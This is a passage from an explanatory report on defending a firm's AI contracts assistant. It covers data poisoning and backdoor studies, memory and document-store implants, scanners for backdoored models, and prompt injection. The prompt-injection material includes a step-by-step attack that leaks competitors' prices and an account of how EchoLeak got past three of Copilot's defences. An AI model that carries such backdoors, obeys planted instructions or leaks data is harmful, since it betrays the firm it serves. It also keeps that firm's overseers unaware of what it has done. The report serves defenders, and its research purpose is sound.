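- 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
- 420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016% of the training data

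When the 600-million-parameter model was trained on the standard amount of text for its size, the same documents made up 0.0035% of about 12 billion tokens. That share fell by a factor of about 22 from the smallest model to the largest, yet the attack worked equally well. If the attack had required a fixed share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

This fits how a model learns a backdoor. Clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the backdoor behaviour, so adding more of it dilutes the poison less than one might expect. Souly and colleagues also suggest that larger models learn more from each example, which would offset any dilution.

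The same pattern appeared in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the trigger made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. In another, an 8-billion-parameter model learned during fine-tuning to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

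Their main result concerns a model that produces gibberish, which is a nuisance for a business but doesn't leak prices or send money to a criminal. They chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They didn't test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and in the experiment with German, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. So 250 poisoned documents were enough for one simple behaviour, but one more useful to an attacker may need many more.

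### A planted command that survives later training

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous backdoor, intended to make a command-line agent download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time, so one planted command would give lasting control over the victim's machine.

The researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, of which 0.1% were poisoned. Each model then went through three more stages of training on clean data, which taught it to follow instructions, avoid harmful answers and use the command line. An outside attacker would have no access to these stages, so the backdoor had to survive them without further poisoning.

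The researchers compared two triggers. One was a rare string of punctuation marks, which an attacker would have to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear in that company's own requests without the attacker's help. The researchers tried each of about 1,000 prompts 32 times and counted a prompt as a success if the model produced the malicious command at least once.

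| Parameters | Ordinary-looking path, 32 tries | Rare string, 32 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

These are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. At 1.7 billion parameters, the result for the ordinary path ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. The rates per attempt are much lower. The largest model produced the command in 50.9% of attempts with the ordinary path and 1.8% with the rare string. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of attempts after the later training, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on standard benchmarks.

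Ordinary-looking triggers measured about nine times as effective as rare strings, but some of that gap probably comes from the tasks used to test them. The prompts with a company path asked for software to be set up, and at least some mentioned a remote set-up script, so a command to download and run a script suited the task. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated jobs, such as finding recently changed files, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The ordinary path is still the more worrying trigger, because the victim supplies it and no filter can remove every mention of a company's name from that company's own work.

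Poisoned documents that stated the link between trigger and command in ordinary prose, as if it were a technical fact, worked far better than sample conversations in which an assistant carried out the command. For the largest model with the ordinary path, the sample conversations achieved only 3.2%. The prose documents are hard to detect by appearance because they resemble any other technical document.

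#### Do the two studies agree?

The second study's main experiment can't show that a few hundred documents can make an agent run an attacker's command, because of what the experiment held constant.

| | Souly and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 13 billion parameters | 4 billion parameters |
| Training text | 6 to 260 billion tokens, more for larger models | 100 billion tokens at every size |
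| Poisoned documents | 100, 250 or 500 | About 500,000 |
| Planted behaviour | Gibberish | Running an attacker's command |
| Later clean training | None in the main experiment | Three stages |

Souly and colleagues tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share by keeping the number fixed and changing the amount of clean text. Hu and colleagues trained every model on the same text with the same amount of poison, so their experiment can't separate the effects of number and share. It tested whether larger models retain a planted command better, and the results suggest that they do. However, the models didn't differ only in size, because the smallest was trained on about 167 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 25.

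Hu and colleagues also made a few single runs with less poison, in which they matched the amount of training text to the size of the model. With 250 poisoned documents, the command never appeared at any model size. This is a good reason not to assume that 250 documents are always enough, though it doesn't refute the earlier finding, which concerned an easier behaviour that didn't have to survive later training. With 50,000 documents, the rare string worked on 20.8% of prompts for a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but on only 0.8% for a 4-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion. This would be evidence that the number of documents needed isn't constant, but the wide differences between repeated runs suggest that single runs are unreliable.

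Researchers also disagree on whether a larger model helps the attacker. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data removed more of a planted bias from larger models than from smaller ones. In a model with 65 million parameters, poison raised the preference for the attacker's company by 18.6 percentage points, of which 7.4 remained after fine-tuning. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, it raised the preference by 19.0 points, of which 2.6 remained. Perhaps a general preference is easier to train away than a link to a specific trigger. But the two teams also used different model sizes, poison and measurements, so nobody can yet tell which difference was responsible.

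The 13-billion- and 4-billion-parameter models are both far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Hu and colleagues expect the problem to be at least as bad in those larger models, but acknowledge that they couldn't afford to check. Leading developers also filter their data in ways they don't publish, and many add a stage of training on selected high-quality text, but the effect of this stage on poisoned data is unknown. Both teams planted the poison themselves, so their results don't show whether any model on sale contains a backdoor.

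### Data that the organisation adds

The manufacturing firm can do little about its supplier's pretraining data except ask questions. It has much more control over the data it adds itself, and an attacker who wants to harm this firm in particular has more reason to target that data. It includes the fine-tuning set and the contract store. If the firm later wants the assistant to recall each supplier's preferences, it will also add a memory, which is a set of notes that software saves in one session and adds to the model's input in later ones.

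| Place | Who could plant something | Which answers it affects | How the firm removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | Anyone who wrote or could edit the exported emails | Potentially all, because it changes the weights | Delete the examples and train again from a clean model |
| Contract store | Anyone who drafts or uploads a contract | Those for which the software fetches the document | Delete or correct the document |
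| Memory | Anyone whose text the assistant reads | Those for which the software adds the note | Delete the note and any later notes based on it |

Only poison in the fine-tuning set creates a backdoor in the model itself. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) uses the term "contextual implants" for hidden conditional instructions in a document store or memory, and stresses that they can make an unaltered model behave as if it had a backdoor. If the firm replaces the model after an attack but keeps the store and the memory, the implant will affect the new model as well.

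#### Fine-tuning sets

According to Li and colleagues, most studies of attacks on fine-tuning assume the attacker can add examples to the training data. Others assume the attacker edits the weights directly, uploads data through a supplier's fine-tuning service, or publishes a poisoned adapter, a small file of weight changes that other people download and apply to their own models.

For the contracts assistant, the concern is the old correspondence. Because the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, the firm can't make itself safe by exporting ten years of email instead of the planned three. The extra clean messages would do little to dilute the poisoned ones, and the extra years might contain more poisoned messages.

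Suppliers wrote half of this correspondence, but a supplier would usually need an employee's help, knowing or not, to plant a backdoor. Developers usually fine-tune a model to reproduce the firm's reply, using the incoming message only as context. A supplier could put a trigger in the incoming message, but someone must also make the firm's replies accept the bad terms. The most obvious candidates are an employee, an intruder who can edit the mailboxes, and whoever prepared the export.

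The same thing can happen by accident, without anyone poisoning the data. Suppose one buyer at the firm always gave 90-day terms to suppliers who mentioned a framework agreement, because a former manager had approved it. The model could learn to offer those terms whenever a supplier mentions such an agreement, and any supplier who noticed could exploit it.

Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training without any trigger. Li and colleagues call this safety alignment drift, a general change in what the model refuses. In their tests, harmless examples were enough to cause it in some models, though the effects varied a lot between models. Other researchers had found that backdoors planted in one language carried over almost perfectly to other languages in larger models, but the transfer failed completely in the models with 1 to 4 billion parameters that Li and colleagues tested. A published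 success rate for one model is therefore a poor guide to the model a firm uses.

#### Document stores

A planted document does harm only if the search software retrieves it for some question and the model then uses it in the answer. An attacker who knows roughly what employees or suppliers will ask can write the document to match. The model doesn't have to be trained on the document, and the attack can work as soon as the document is in the store.

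An attacker may plant a false fact or an instruction. Suppose an attacker changes the notice period in a stored supplier contract to 30 days, when the signed version says 90. The assistant will find the passage, quote it accurately and give the wrong notice period. The model has worked as intended, and training it to ignore instructions in documents would not prevent this error. The firm needs to make sure that the stored text matches the signed original.

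An instruction can do harm without stating anything false. For example, a sentence in an attachment to the contract might tell any automated reader to include other suppliers' prices in its reply. This is prompt injection through a stored document, and it does harm only if the model follows instructions it finds in documents. Comparing the text with the signed original might not reveal the problem, because the supplier could have put the sentence in the original.

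Planted text can contain both a false fact and an instruction. Suppose a supplier uploads a version of its contract with an added clause, which says that the parties have agreed to 90-day payment terms and that all correspondence about payment must confirm them. The firm never agreed to those terms, so the first part is false, and the second part is an instruction. If the assistant then confirms the terms to the supplier in writing, a tester reading the log might not be able to tell which part caused the reply. A filter that looks for commands would also have difficulty picking out the instruction, because contracts consist largely of sentences about what people must do. Comparing the upload with the signed contract would reveal the added clause whichever part caused the reply, but not if the signatory had overlooked the clause and signed a version that included it.

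#### Agent memory

An attacker who can reach the assistant only once can use its memory to influence it repeatedly. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of this attack that could be used against the contracts assistant through its mailbox. A single crafted email leaves a dormant entry in the agent's memory, which takes effect in a later session when the user turns to a sensitive subject. By then the email may be weeks old and no longer part of the model's input.

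*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on six models that were current in May 2026. The researchers hid text in realistic documents, such as news articles, legal filings and code, to make the assistant save a false note about its user. The attacker couldn't see or edit the memory and took no part in later sessions. The study measured how often the assistant saved the note, how often the software retrieved it in a new session, and how often a retrieved note changed what the assistant did. The table gives the results for notes meant to change an agent's actions, when the later task was on a related subject.

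| Model | Note saved | Saved note retrieved | Retrieved note acted on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |

The models differed mainly in how readily they saved the note. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely did, but when the researchers put the notes into its memory themselves, it acted on 60% of those that the software retrieved. So it resisted the attack mostly at the saving stage. It was less resistant to notes meant to change only its conversation, such as a false preference, and saved 64.2% of them.

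These percentages each apply to one stage, and the whole attack succeeds less often. The full sequence, from document to harmful action, worked in 3% to 66% of cases on related tasks, depending on the model, and in 0% to 5% on unrelated ones. The low rate on unrelated tasks is less reassuring for a specialised tool than for a general assistant. If the contracts assistant saved a note that the firm always copies a certain outside address on renewals, related tasks would come up constantly, because renewals are a large part of its work.

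Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a sample of attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false note in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers chose the sample from attacks that had already succeeded, so the results confirm that the weakness exists in real products but give little indication of how often attacks would succeed.

*MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark of ten agents, measured the effect of the false entries once they were in place. The entries shifted 55% to 67% of responses towards the attacker's goal, although the same agents completed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly without them. Entries that arrived through other agents or tool results did more damage than those that arrived through the user's own messages. The contracts assistant gets nearly all its material from outsiders' emails and searches of the store, so a firm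 that tested the assistant's memory only by typing into a chat window would probably underestimate the risk.

A firm can reduce the danger by letting the assistant save less, but the assistant will then be less useful for long tasks. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that saving and retrieving notes freely helps agents with such tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. For the contracts assistant, a memory limited to a few fixed fields, such as each supplier's contact person and preferred language, would leave much less room for a planted note than free text would.

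In some tools, people also write the memory. Programmers who use coding agents often keep a guidance file in each project, which the agent loads at the start of every session and trusts. Anyone who can get a change to that file accepted can influence the code the agent writes. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested malicious versions of such files on 36 programming tasks. Some of the files presented removing security checks as good engineering practice. One agent, Claude Code, mentioned the file in about two thirds of its final messages. The other, OpenCode, mentioned it almost only in its intermediate reasoning, which a developer may never open. Agents sometimes wrote vulnerable code even after identifying the file as an attack.

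## Whether poisoning can be found before deployment

What an assessor can do to find poisoning depends on what they can see: the training data, the model's weights, or only its answers.

| Access | Typical case | Checks it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | An organisation's own fine-tuning set | Trace each example to its source; search for unwanted replies; filter or rewrite examples before training |
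| Weights | A downloaded open-weight model | Compare the model with a trusted version; scan it for memorised poison; study its internal activity |
| Answers only | A finished product, or a model behind an API | Send it inputs and examine what comes back |

The manufacturing firm can inspect its own fine-tuning data and query the finished contracts assistant. It has to ask the AI supplier for any check on the weights.

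### Why ordinary acceptance tests fail

A backdoored model can pass a buyer's acceptance test because the typical tasks used to check that the tool works well don't contain the trigger. Hu and colleagues planted a malicious command in models during pretraining and compared them with clean models on standard benchmarks of science and common-sense questions. At 4 billion parameters, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. On a set of ordinary command-line tasks, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in 0.0% of their answers.

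Testing a model on a million supplier emails reveals no more about a backdoor than testing it on a thousand if none of them contains the trigger. Guessing the trigger at random is also impractical, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token phrases.

### Searching for the trigger

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tested whether an assessor who has the model's weights can do better. They built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, a model would comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, turn negative in tone, or disparage one named person. The assessor knows which of these behaviours to look for, but has no training data and no clean copy of the model.

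Three of the search methods tested use gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the output. They start with an arbitrary string and keep replacing tokens to make the feared behaviour more likely. None of the three recovered a planted trigger. Instead, they found generic jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to drop its restrictions whether or not it has been poisoned.

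A cruder method did better. The researchers drew about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary and added the planted trigger. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the model misbehaved. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

So a trigger often stands out once somebody tries it. But the researchers had included the trigger in their list of candidates, and they inserted it at the position in the prompt where the model had been trained to respond to it. A real defender has neither advantage. They could still test every single token, because even a large vocabulary has only about 150,000. But there are about 22.5 billion two-token phrases, and testing each with 150 prompts would require more than 3 trillion model responses, compared with 3.6 million for the list of 24,000.

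Some of the triggers' first-place rankings also mean little. In one 4-billion-parameter model that sorted messages into safe and unsafe, 97% of the random candidates made it call harmful messages safe, so nobody could have told the trigger from the rest. In two other cases the trigger ranked 23rd and 345th, below random tokens that worked better. The backdoor against a named person works whenever someone discusses that person, with no special phrase, so a defender who doesn't already suspect the name has nothing to search for.

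The success of random tokens is useful evidence, because a sound model shouldn't abandon its restrictions when someone adds an arbitrary word. Hughes and colleagues therefore treat it as a warning sign when a model is unusually easy to jailbreak, even if nobody can find a trigger. The check is easy to run, but it can't identify the cause, since harmless fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training. A model that fails needs attention whatever the cause, but one that passes may still have a backdoor unrelated to safety rules, such as one that makes it accept 90-day payment terms.

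They also found a partial exception to the rule that poisoned models score normally on benchmarks. Average scores stayed within about 2.5 points of those of clean models, but scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, moved by up to 10 points. Backdoors that stopped a model from refusing requests lowered the score, while those that changed its tone tended to raise it. To notice such a shift, an assessor needs the score of a matching model trained without the poison, which this defender doesn't have.

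### Scanning the weights

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found a way to narrow the search. Models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Their scanner has four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's message, under 510 different settings for choosing the next token. A backdoored model often responds with poisoned training examples, trigger included.
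2. It collects the fragments of text that recur in these outputs.
3. It ranks the fragments by three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and that output differs from what the model would otherwise write.
4. It adds the ten best candidates to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

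The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, and 5 of 6 with one that produces insecure code. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Detection was easier because a backdoor can be set off without the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token drawn at random from the five-token trigger worked about half the time. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of the same result.

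According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the company's scanner needs the model files, so it doesn't work on a model that the customer can reach only through an API. It works best when the backdoor produces a fixed response. Its last step needs a measure of the bad behaviour, and the researchers wrote one for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Scanning for a backdoor that produces unfavourable contract terms would require a new measure.

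The scanner fails if the model hasn't memorised its poisoned training examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, tested it on their own backdoor, which responds to the meaning of a prompt rather than a set phrase. They found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the poisoned examples. In the contracts assistant, the scanner might miss a trigger such as "any renewal request that mentions a certain port" for the same reason.

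Other scanners compare a fine-tuned model with the original. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks tokens by how much the changes in the weights affect them, relative to a few clean fine-tuned versions. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar then trained eight backdoored models to keep this measurement low, as an attacker who knew about it could. The method failed on all eight, and their backdoors still worked every time.

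A scan that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean. Khilar also summarises proofs that, for certain types of neural network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will detect. The proofs don't cover an attacker who can only poison training data, and a backdoor that a model learned from examples may be easier to find. In practice, some scanners can't confirm that a clean model is clean. The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) labelled four of five backdoored models as backdoored, but it labelled the fifth "suspicious", along with all 17 clean models.

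### Scanning with answers only

An assessor who sees only a model's answers can still look for one particular behaviour. In *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning*, Yan, Arora and colleagues (2026) built a scanner for code-completion models. It relies on poisoned models' tendency to write the rest of the malicious code when given its first token, even without the trigger.

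The scanner takes 20 harmless pieces of unfinished code, adds a candidate token to the end of each, and collects the completions. It repeats this for every token in a vocabulary. When the completions keep sharing the same structure, another language model checks whether that structure contains the security flaw in question. On 117 models, 90 of them poisoned, the scanner was more than 97% accurate.

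The defender has to name the flaw in advance and supply code in which it could occur, so a pass covers only the flaws on the defender's list. The researchers tested three well-known flaws.

The manufacturing firm can name the behaviour it fears, but the method would be hard to apply to its assistant. A code-completion model continues whatever text it receives, whereas some chat services don't let the customer write the first words of the answer. Even if the firm could start a reply with "We accept", an unpoisoned model might well go on to accept the terms too.

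### Cleaning the training data

An assessor who has the training data can act before the model is trained on it. Halloran and Bhatt (*Be Kind, Rewrite*, 2026) had a language model rewrite every training example, using similar harmless examples as a guide, and then fine-tuned models on the rewritten text. They tested this against five types of backdoor on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On average, the share of triggered prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 74.6% to 30.7%. In a timed run, rewriting made the whole process take 38.5% longer.

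This is a large improvement, but the backdoors still worked on almost a third of triggered prompts. These backdoors made models give harmful answers, which a rewriting model can recognise. But a polite email that accepts 90-day terms looks harmless, and a faithful rewrite would keep the acceptance.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, give a stronger reason to doubt that filtering and rewriting are enough. They told one model to love a chosen target, in one case the United Kingdom, and had it give brief answers to general requests, such as converting a temperature. They removed every answer with a detectable reference to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. After this training, GPT-4.1 named the United Kingdom in about half of its answers to questions about its favourite things.

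None of the 11 defences tested reliably stopped the attack. In the main comparison, no filter caught more than 6% of the poisoned examples, even when the filtering model had a full description of the attack. Paraphrasing every answer cut GPT-4.1's preference for the United Kingdom only from 50% to 44%, but it had a larger effect in some other cases, such as cutting GPT-4.1 Mini's preference for Ronald Reagan from 78% to 24%. Directly questioning the finished models exposed the plain version of the attack, but worked much less well when the preference depended on a trigger.

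In most of these experiments every training example was poisoned, and the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data. For simple backdoors, Souly and colleagues had found that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. An attacker who altered 200 of the manufacturing firm's 10,000 emails would probably achieve little with this method, but the supplier of a complete fine-tuning set could use it. A buyer can't rely on reading such a set to detect the poisoning, and needs to know who made it and how.

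### Prevention and recovery

Since detection is unreliable, much of the protection has to come from controlling what enters the tool and being able to undo it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partner agencies recommend tracking where data comes from, signing it digitally and storing it securely. These and related measures each stop some attacks and miss others:

| Measure | What it stops or exposes | What it misses |
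|---|---|---|
| Source and date records | Examples from unknown or compromised sources | Bad examples from a trusted source |
| Cryptographic hashes | Changes to a file after someone computed its hash | Poison that was already in the file |
| Restricted write access to stores and memory | Planting by people without permission | Poison that an authorised person or program adds, knowingly or not |
| Held-out comparison before and after fine-tuning | Changes in behaviour that appear on the test messages | A backdoor whose trigger is absent from those messages |
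| A known good version to restore | Continuing harm after someone discovers poison | The original attack, and any poison older than the saved version |

The contracts assistant needs all five, starting with the old correspondence. For each pair of messages, the firm should record the source mailbox, the dates of the original email and the export, and who could edit the email between those dates. If the firm later learns that an intruder used one buyer's account in March, it can find and remove the affected pairs. It can also compare the exported emails with old backups of the mail server to find any that someone altered after the backup.

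The firm is better placed than the defender in *ToxScreen*, because any trigger planted through its fine-tuning set must appear somewhere in that set. The firm can search the replies for concessions it never makes, though it will miss any that nobody thought to look for. If 200 of the 10,000 replies accept 90-day terms, a search for payment periods should find most of them, and the suppliers' messages will show what those cases have in common. The same search would also find the innocent case, where one buyer really did give such terms to suppliers with a framework agreement.

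Before fine-tuning, the firm should also hold out some of the pairs at random. If it holds out 1,000 of the 10,000, they will include about 20 of the 200 altered pairs, whose messages contain the trigger. The firm should then run all the held-out messages through the model before and after fine-tuning, read the replies in which the terms changed, and judge them against its own payment policy. Software that scores replies by their similarity to the recorded ones would miss the backdoor, because the recorded replies in the altered pairs also accept 90-day terms.

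The comparison fails if someone alters the training file after the firm has set the held-out pairs aside. Hashes, the cryptographic fingerprints that also protect some image datasets, can reveal such a change. The firm computes the file's hash when it approves the export, and the AI supplier checks it just before training. If the hashes differ, the firm should quarantine or discard the file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025) reports that the US National Security Agency's guidance recommends this. The firm must keep its copy of the hash where nobody who can edit the file can replace the hash.

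A matching hash shows only that a file is the expected one. As Tanveer points out, a hash supplied with a malicious model doesn't make the model safe. AI News reports that the European standard defining the roles of developer and system operator requires developers to provide hashes for model components. Customers who check these hashes still learn nothing about the model's training data.

For the contract store, the firm can let only two or three employees add documents, and keep suppliers' uploads in a separate area until someone has compared them with the signed contracts. This would stop a supplier from replacing a contract unnoticed, but it would not catch a harmful clause in the signed version. If the assistant later gets a memory, the software should restrict entries to a few fixed fields and record which email each one came from.

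Finally, the firm needs a version to go back to. It should save dated copies of the fine-tuning set, the contract store, the system prompt and any memory, and the exact version of the model. Restoring only one of them may leave poison in another. The source records help the firm decide how far back to go. The altered emails could be more than a year old, so every fine-tuned version of the assistant might contain the backdoor. The AI supplier might also no longer offer fine-tuning by the time anyone discovers the backdoor. The firm should therefore also test a version that uses the supplier's original model without fine-tuning, even if its replies sound less like the firm's own.

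## Prompt injection

A supplier could attack the contracts assistant by email on its first day in use, even if the training data were clean and the contract store well guarded. Prompt injection requires only text that the model will treat as an instruction, so the attacker needs no access to the model, its training data or the firm's network.

### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker uses the tool and types text that overrides the operator's instructions. For example, a customer might get a shop's chat assistant to reveal its confidential system prompt. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker can't use the tool but writes text that it later reads. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to approve it for interview. When a recruiter's system passes the CV to a model for scoring,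 the model may follow the instruction instead of assessing the applicant.

Several other attacks resemble these two:

| Attack | Who writes the text | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | The tool's user | The model follows the user against the operator's instructions | A buyer gets the contracts assistant to offer terms that its system prompt forbids |
| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider whose text the tool reads | The model follows the outsider as if it were the user or operator | A supplier's attachment makes the assistant email out a competitor's prices |
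| Jailbreaking | Usually the tool's user | The model drops the restrictions its developer trained into it | An employee gets the assistant to write malware |
| Data poisoning | Anyone who can alter what the model learns from | Training changes the model itself | Altered old emails make the assistant accept 90-day terms |
| SQL injection | A visitor to a website | The database runs the visitor's entry as a command | A command typed into a search box deletes the firm's supplier list |

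Poisoning and injection overlap when an attacker plants an instruction in a document store or an agent's memory.

Researchers disagree on how to distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking. In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) say that a jailbreak overrides the model's own safety training, while an injection overrides instructions from an application or user. Some attacks do both. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) define the terms by the attacker instead. A jailbreak comes from the user, and an injection comes from a third party whose interests conflict with those of the user or the model's owner. A buyer who persuades the contracts assistant to ignore the firm's payment policy therefore commits an injection under the first definition but not the second. A firm that receives an injection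 score from a model supplier should ask whether the tested attacks came from users or third parties. For the contracts assistant, the firm mostly needs evidence about attacks from outsiders.

### Why the comparison with SQL injection misleads

David C considers it dangerous for security staff to expect prompt injection to decline as SQL injection did, because a language model has no enforced boundary between instructions and data. SQL injection, an attack that uses database commands, peaked around 2010, according to David C, and is now rare on websites. Parameterised queries protect databases against it, but language models have no equivalent protection.

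David C suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but he argues that they can't fully fix it in a language model. He concludes that an organisation should reduce the chance and impact of an attack, and should not use a language model where it can't tolerate the remaining risk.

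The difference between prompt injection and SQL injection affects what a firm buys and what it asks suppliers. David C warns against relying on filters that block phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. A manager who has SQL injection in mind might buy such a filter, or ask whether the AI supplier has fixed the flaw. David C also advises buyers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection altogether.

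His argument shows that nothing in a model's design guarantees that it will keep instructions separate from data, but not how often a model will confuse the two. A purchasing clerk also finds the manager's orders and strangers' requests in the same inbox, written in the same language, and usually knows whose to follow. Developers are trying to train models to make the same distinction.

### Training models to rank instructions by source

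The main defence against prompt injection is the instruction hierarchy, which ranks instructions by source. *IH-Challenge*, an OpenAI study (Guo, Ceron Uribe et al., 2026), uses four ranks: system, developer, user and tool. The system rank covers instructions from the model's supplier, and the developer rank covers those from whoever built the application. The tool rank covers anything a tool call returns, such as a web page or a contract.

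They define the correct behaviour as a procedure. It begins with the set B of all possible responses and takes the ranks in order from the top. If C is the set of responses that satisfy the instructions at the current rank, then

- B becomes B ∩ C, the responses in both sets, if there are any
- B stays as it was if there are none, and the model ignores the conflicting instruction.

Suppose the contracts assistant's system prompt forbids disclosing one supplier's prices to another, and a stored contract contains an instruction to include competitors' prices in every reply. The two instructions conflict, so a model that follows the procedure ignores the one in the contract. But if the contract contains an instruction to copy every reply to an outside address, and the system prompt has no rule about copying, there is no conflict and the model should comply under the procedure. The ranking therefore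 protects the firm only against actions that the firm has anticipated and forbidden.

A stricter policy gives outsiders' text no authority. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several suppliers' documents, report that this policy covers retrieved documents, uploaded files and text quoted inside a user's message. The firm can write this policy into its system prompt. It should also check where its software puts incoming mail. If the software pastes a supplier's email into the place reserved for the user, without marking it as a quotation, the model may give it a user's authority.

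Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on simple conflicts of this kind, such as a system message with instructions to protect a PIN, followed by a message meant to extract it. They paid 127 people to attack the model before and after training. The attackers could revise their attempts after each response, and usually competed for a $510 bounty on each combination of model and task type.

| Model | Tasks in which the attacker succeeded | Average attempts per task | Success per attempt |
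|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.2% | 33 | 1.5% |
| After training | 11.7% | 52 | 0.4% |
| After training, with a second check of each answer | 7.1% | 43 | 0.2% |

Training cut the attackers' success by about two thirds even though they tried harder. It also made the model slightly less helpful. Judges preferred its answers to an older OpenAI model's 66% of the time, down from 71%.

Training raised the model's score on OpenAI's fixed list of injection attacks from 44% to 100%. But when the researchers then trained another model to attack it, the attacker's success rate climbed steadily. Repeated attempts against a parameterised query, by contrast, gain an attacker nothing. The results therefore support David C's view that training makes attacks less likely to work but does not create a security boundary. The reduction is still large enough to make training worthwhile.

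### An attack on the contracts assistant

Consider a supplier who is negotiating a renewal and wants to know what its competitors charge. If the assistant can send mail without approval, an attack could go like this:

1. The supplier sends an email with an ordinary question about delivery dates. The attachment includes a passage asking whoever handles the message to add other suppliers' current prices to the reply. It contains no malicious software, so a conventional virus scanner has nothing to find.
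2. The firm's software copies the email and the attachment into the model's input, and the model treats the passage as part of its task.
3. The model produces a tool call that searches the contract store for those prices. The software runs the search because the assistant's account may read every contract.
4. The model writes a reply containing the prices and produces a call to send it. The software sends the email, and the prices leave the firm.

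The attack uses only the software's everyday functions. The supplier isn't allowed to read the contract store, but the assistant's account is, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. A log would record a search and a sent email, both under the correct account. To detect the attack, someone would have to notice that the search terms had little to do with the supplier's question.

The attacker can also try to hide what happened from the firm's employees. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out that users tend to read only an agent's final response. An employee who saw the summary "Answered supplier's question about delivery dates" would have no reason to open the email.

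### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security demonstrated a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, a widely used assistant that can read an employee's email and files. A single email from outside the organisation could make it leak confidential data without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers called the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public register of software vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711.

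*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the attack worked. The attacker's email contained instructions that looked like a normal request to a human reader. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material. Its answer included an image with confidential details encoded in the image's web address. The employee's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server. The employee would have seen a broken image at most.

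Microsoft had defences against each step of this attack. A classifier checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved domains limited where images could come from. The researchers got past all three, and avoided the domain restriction by routing the request through an approved Microsoft service.

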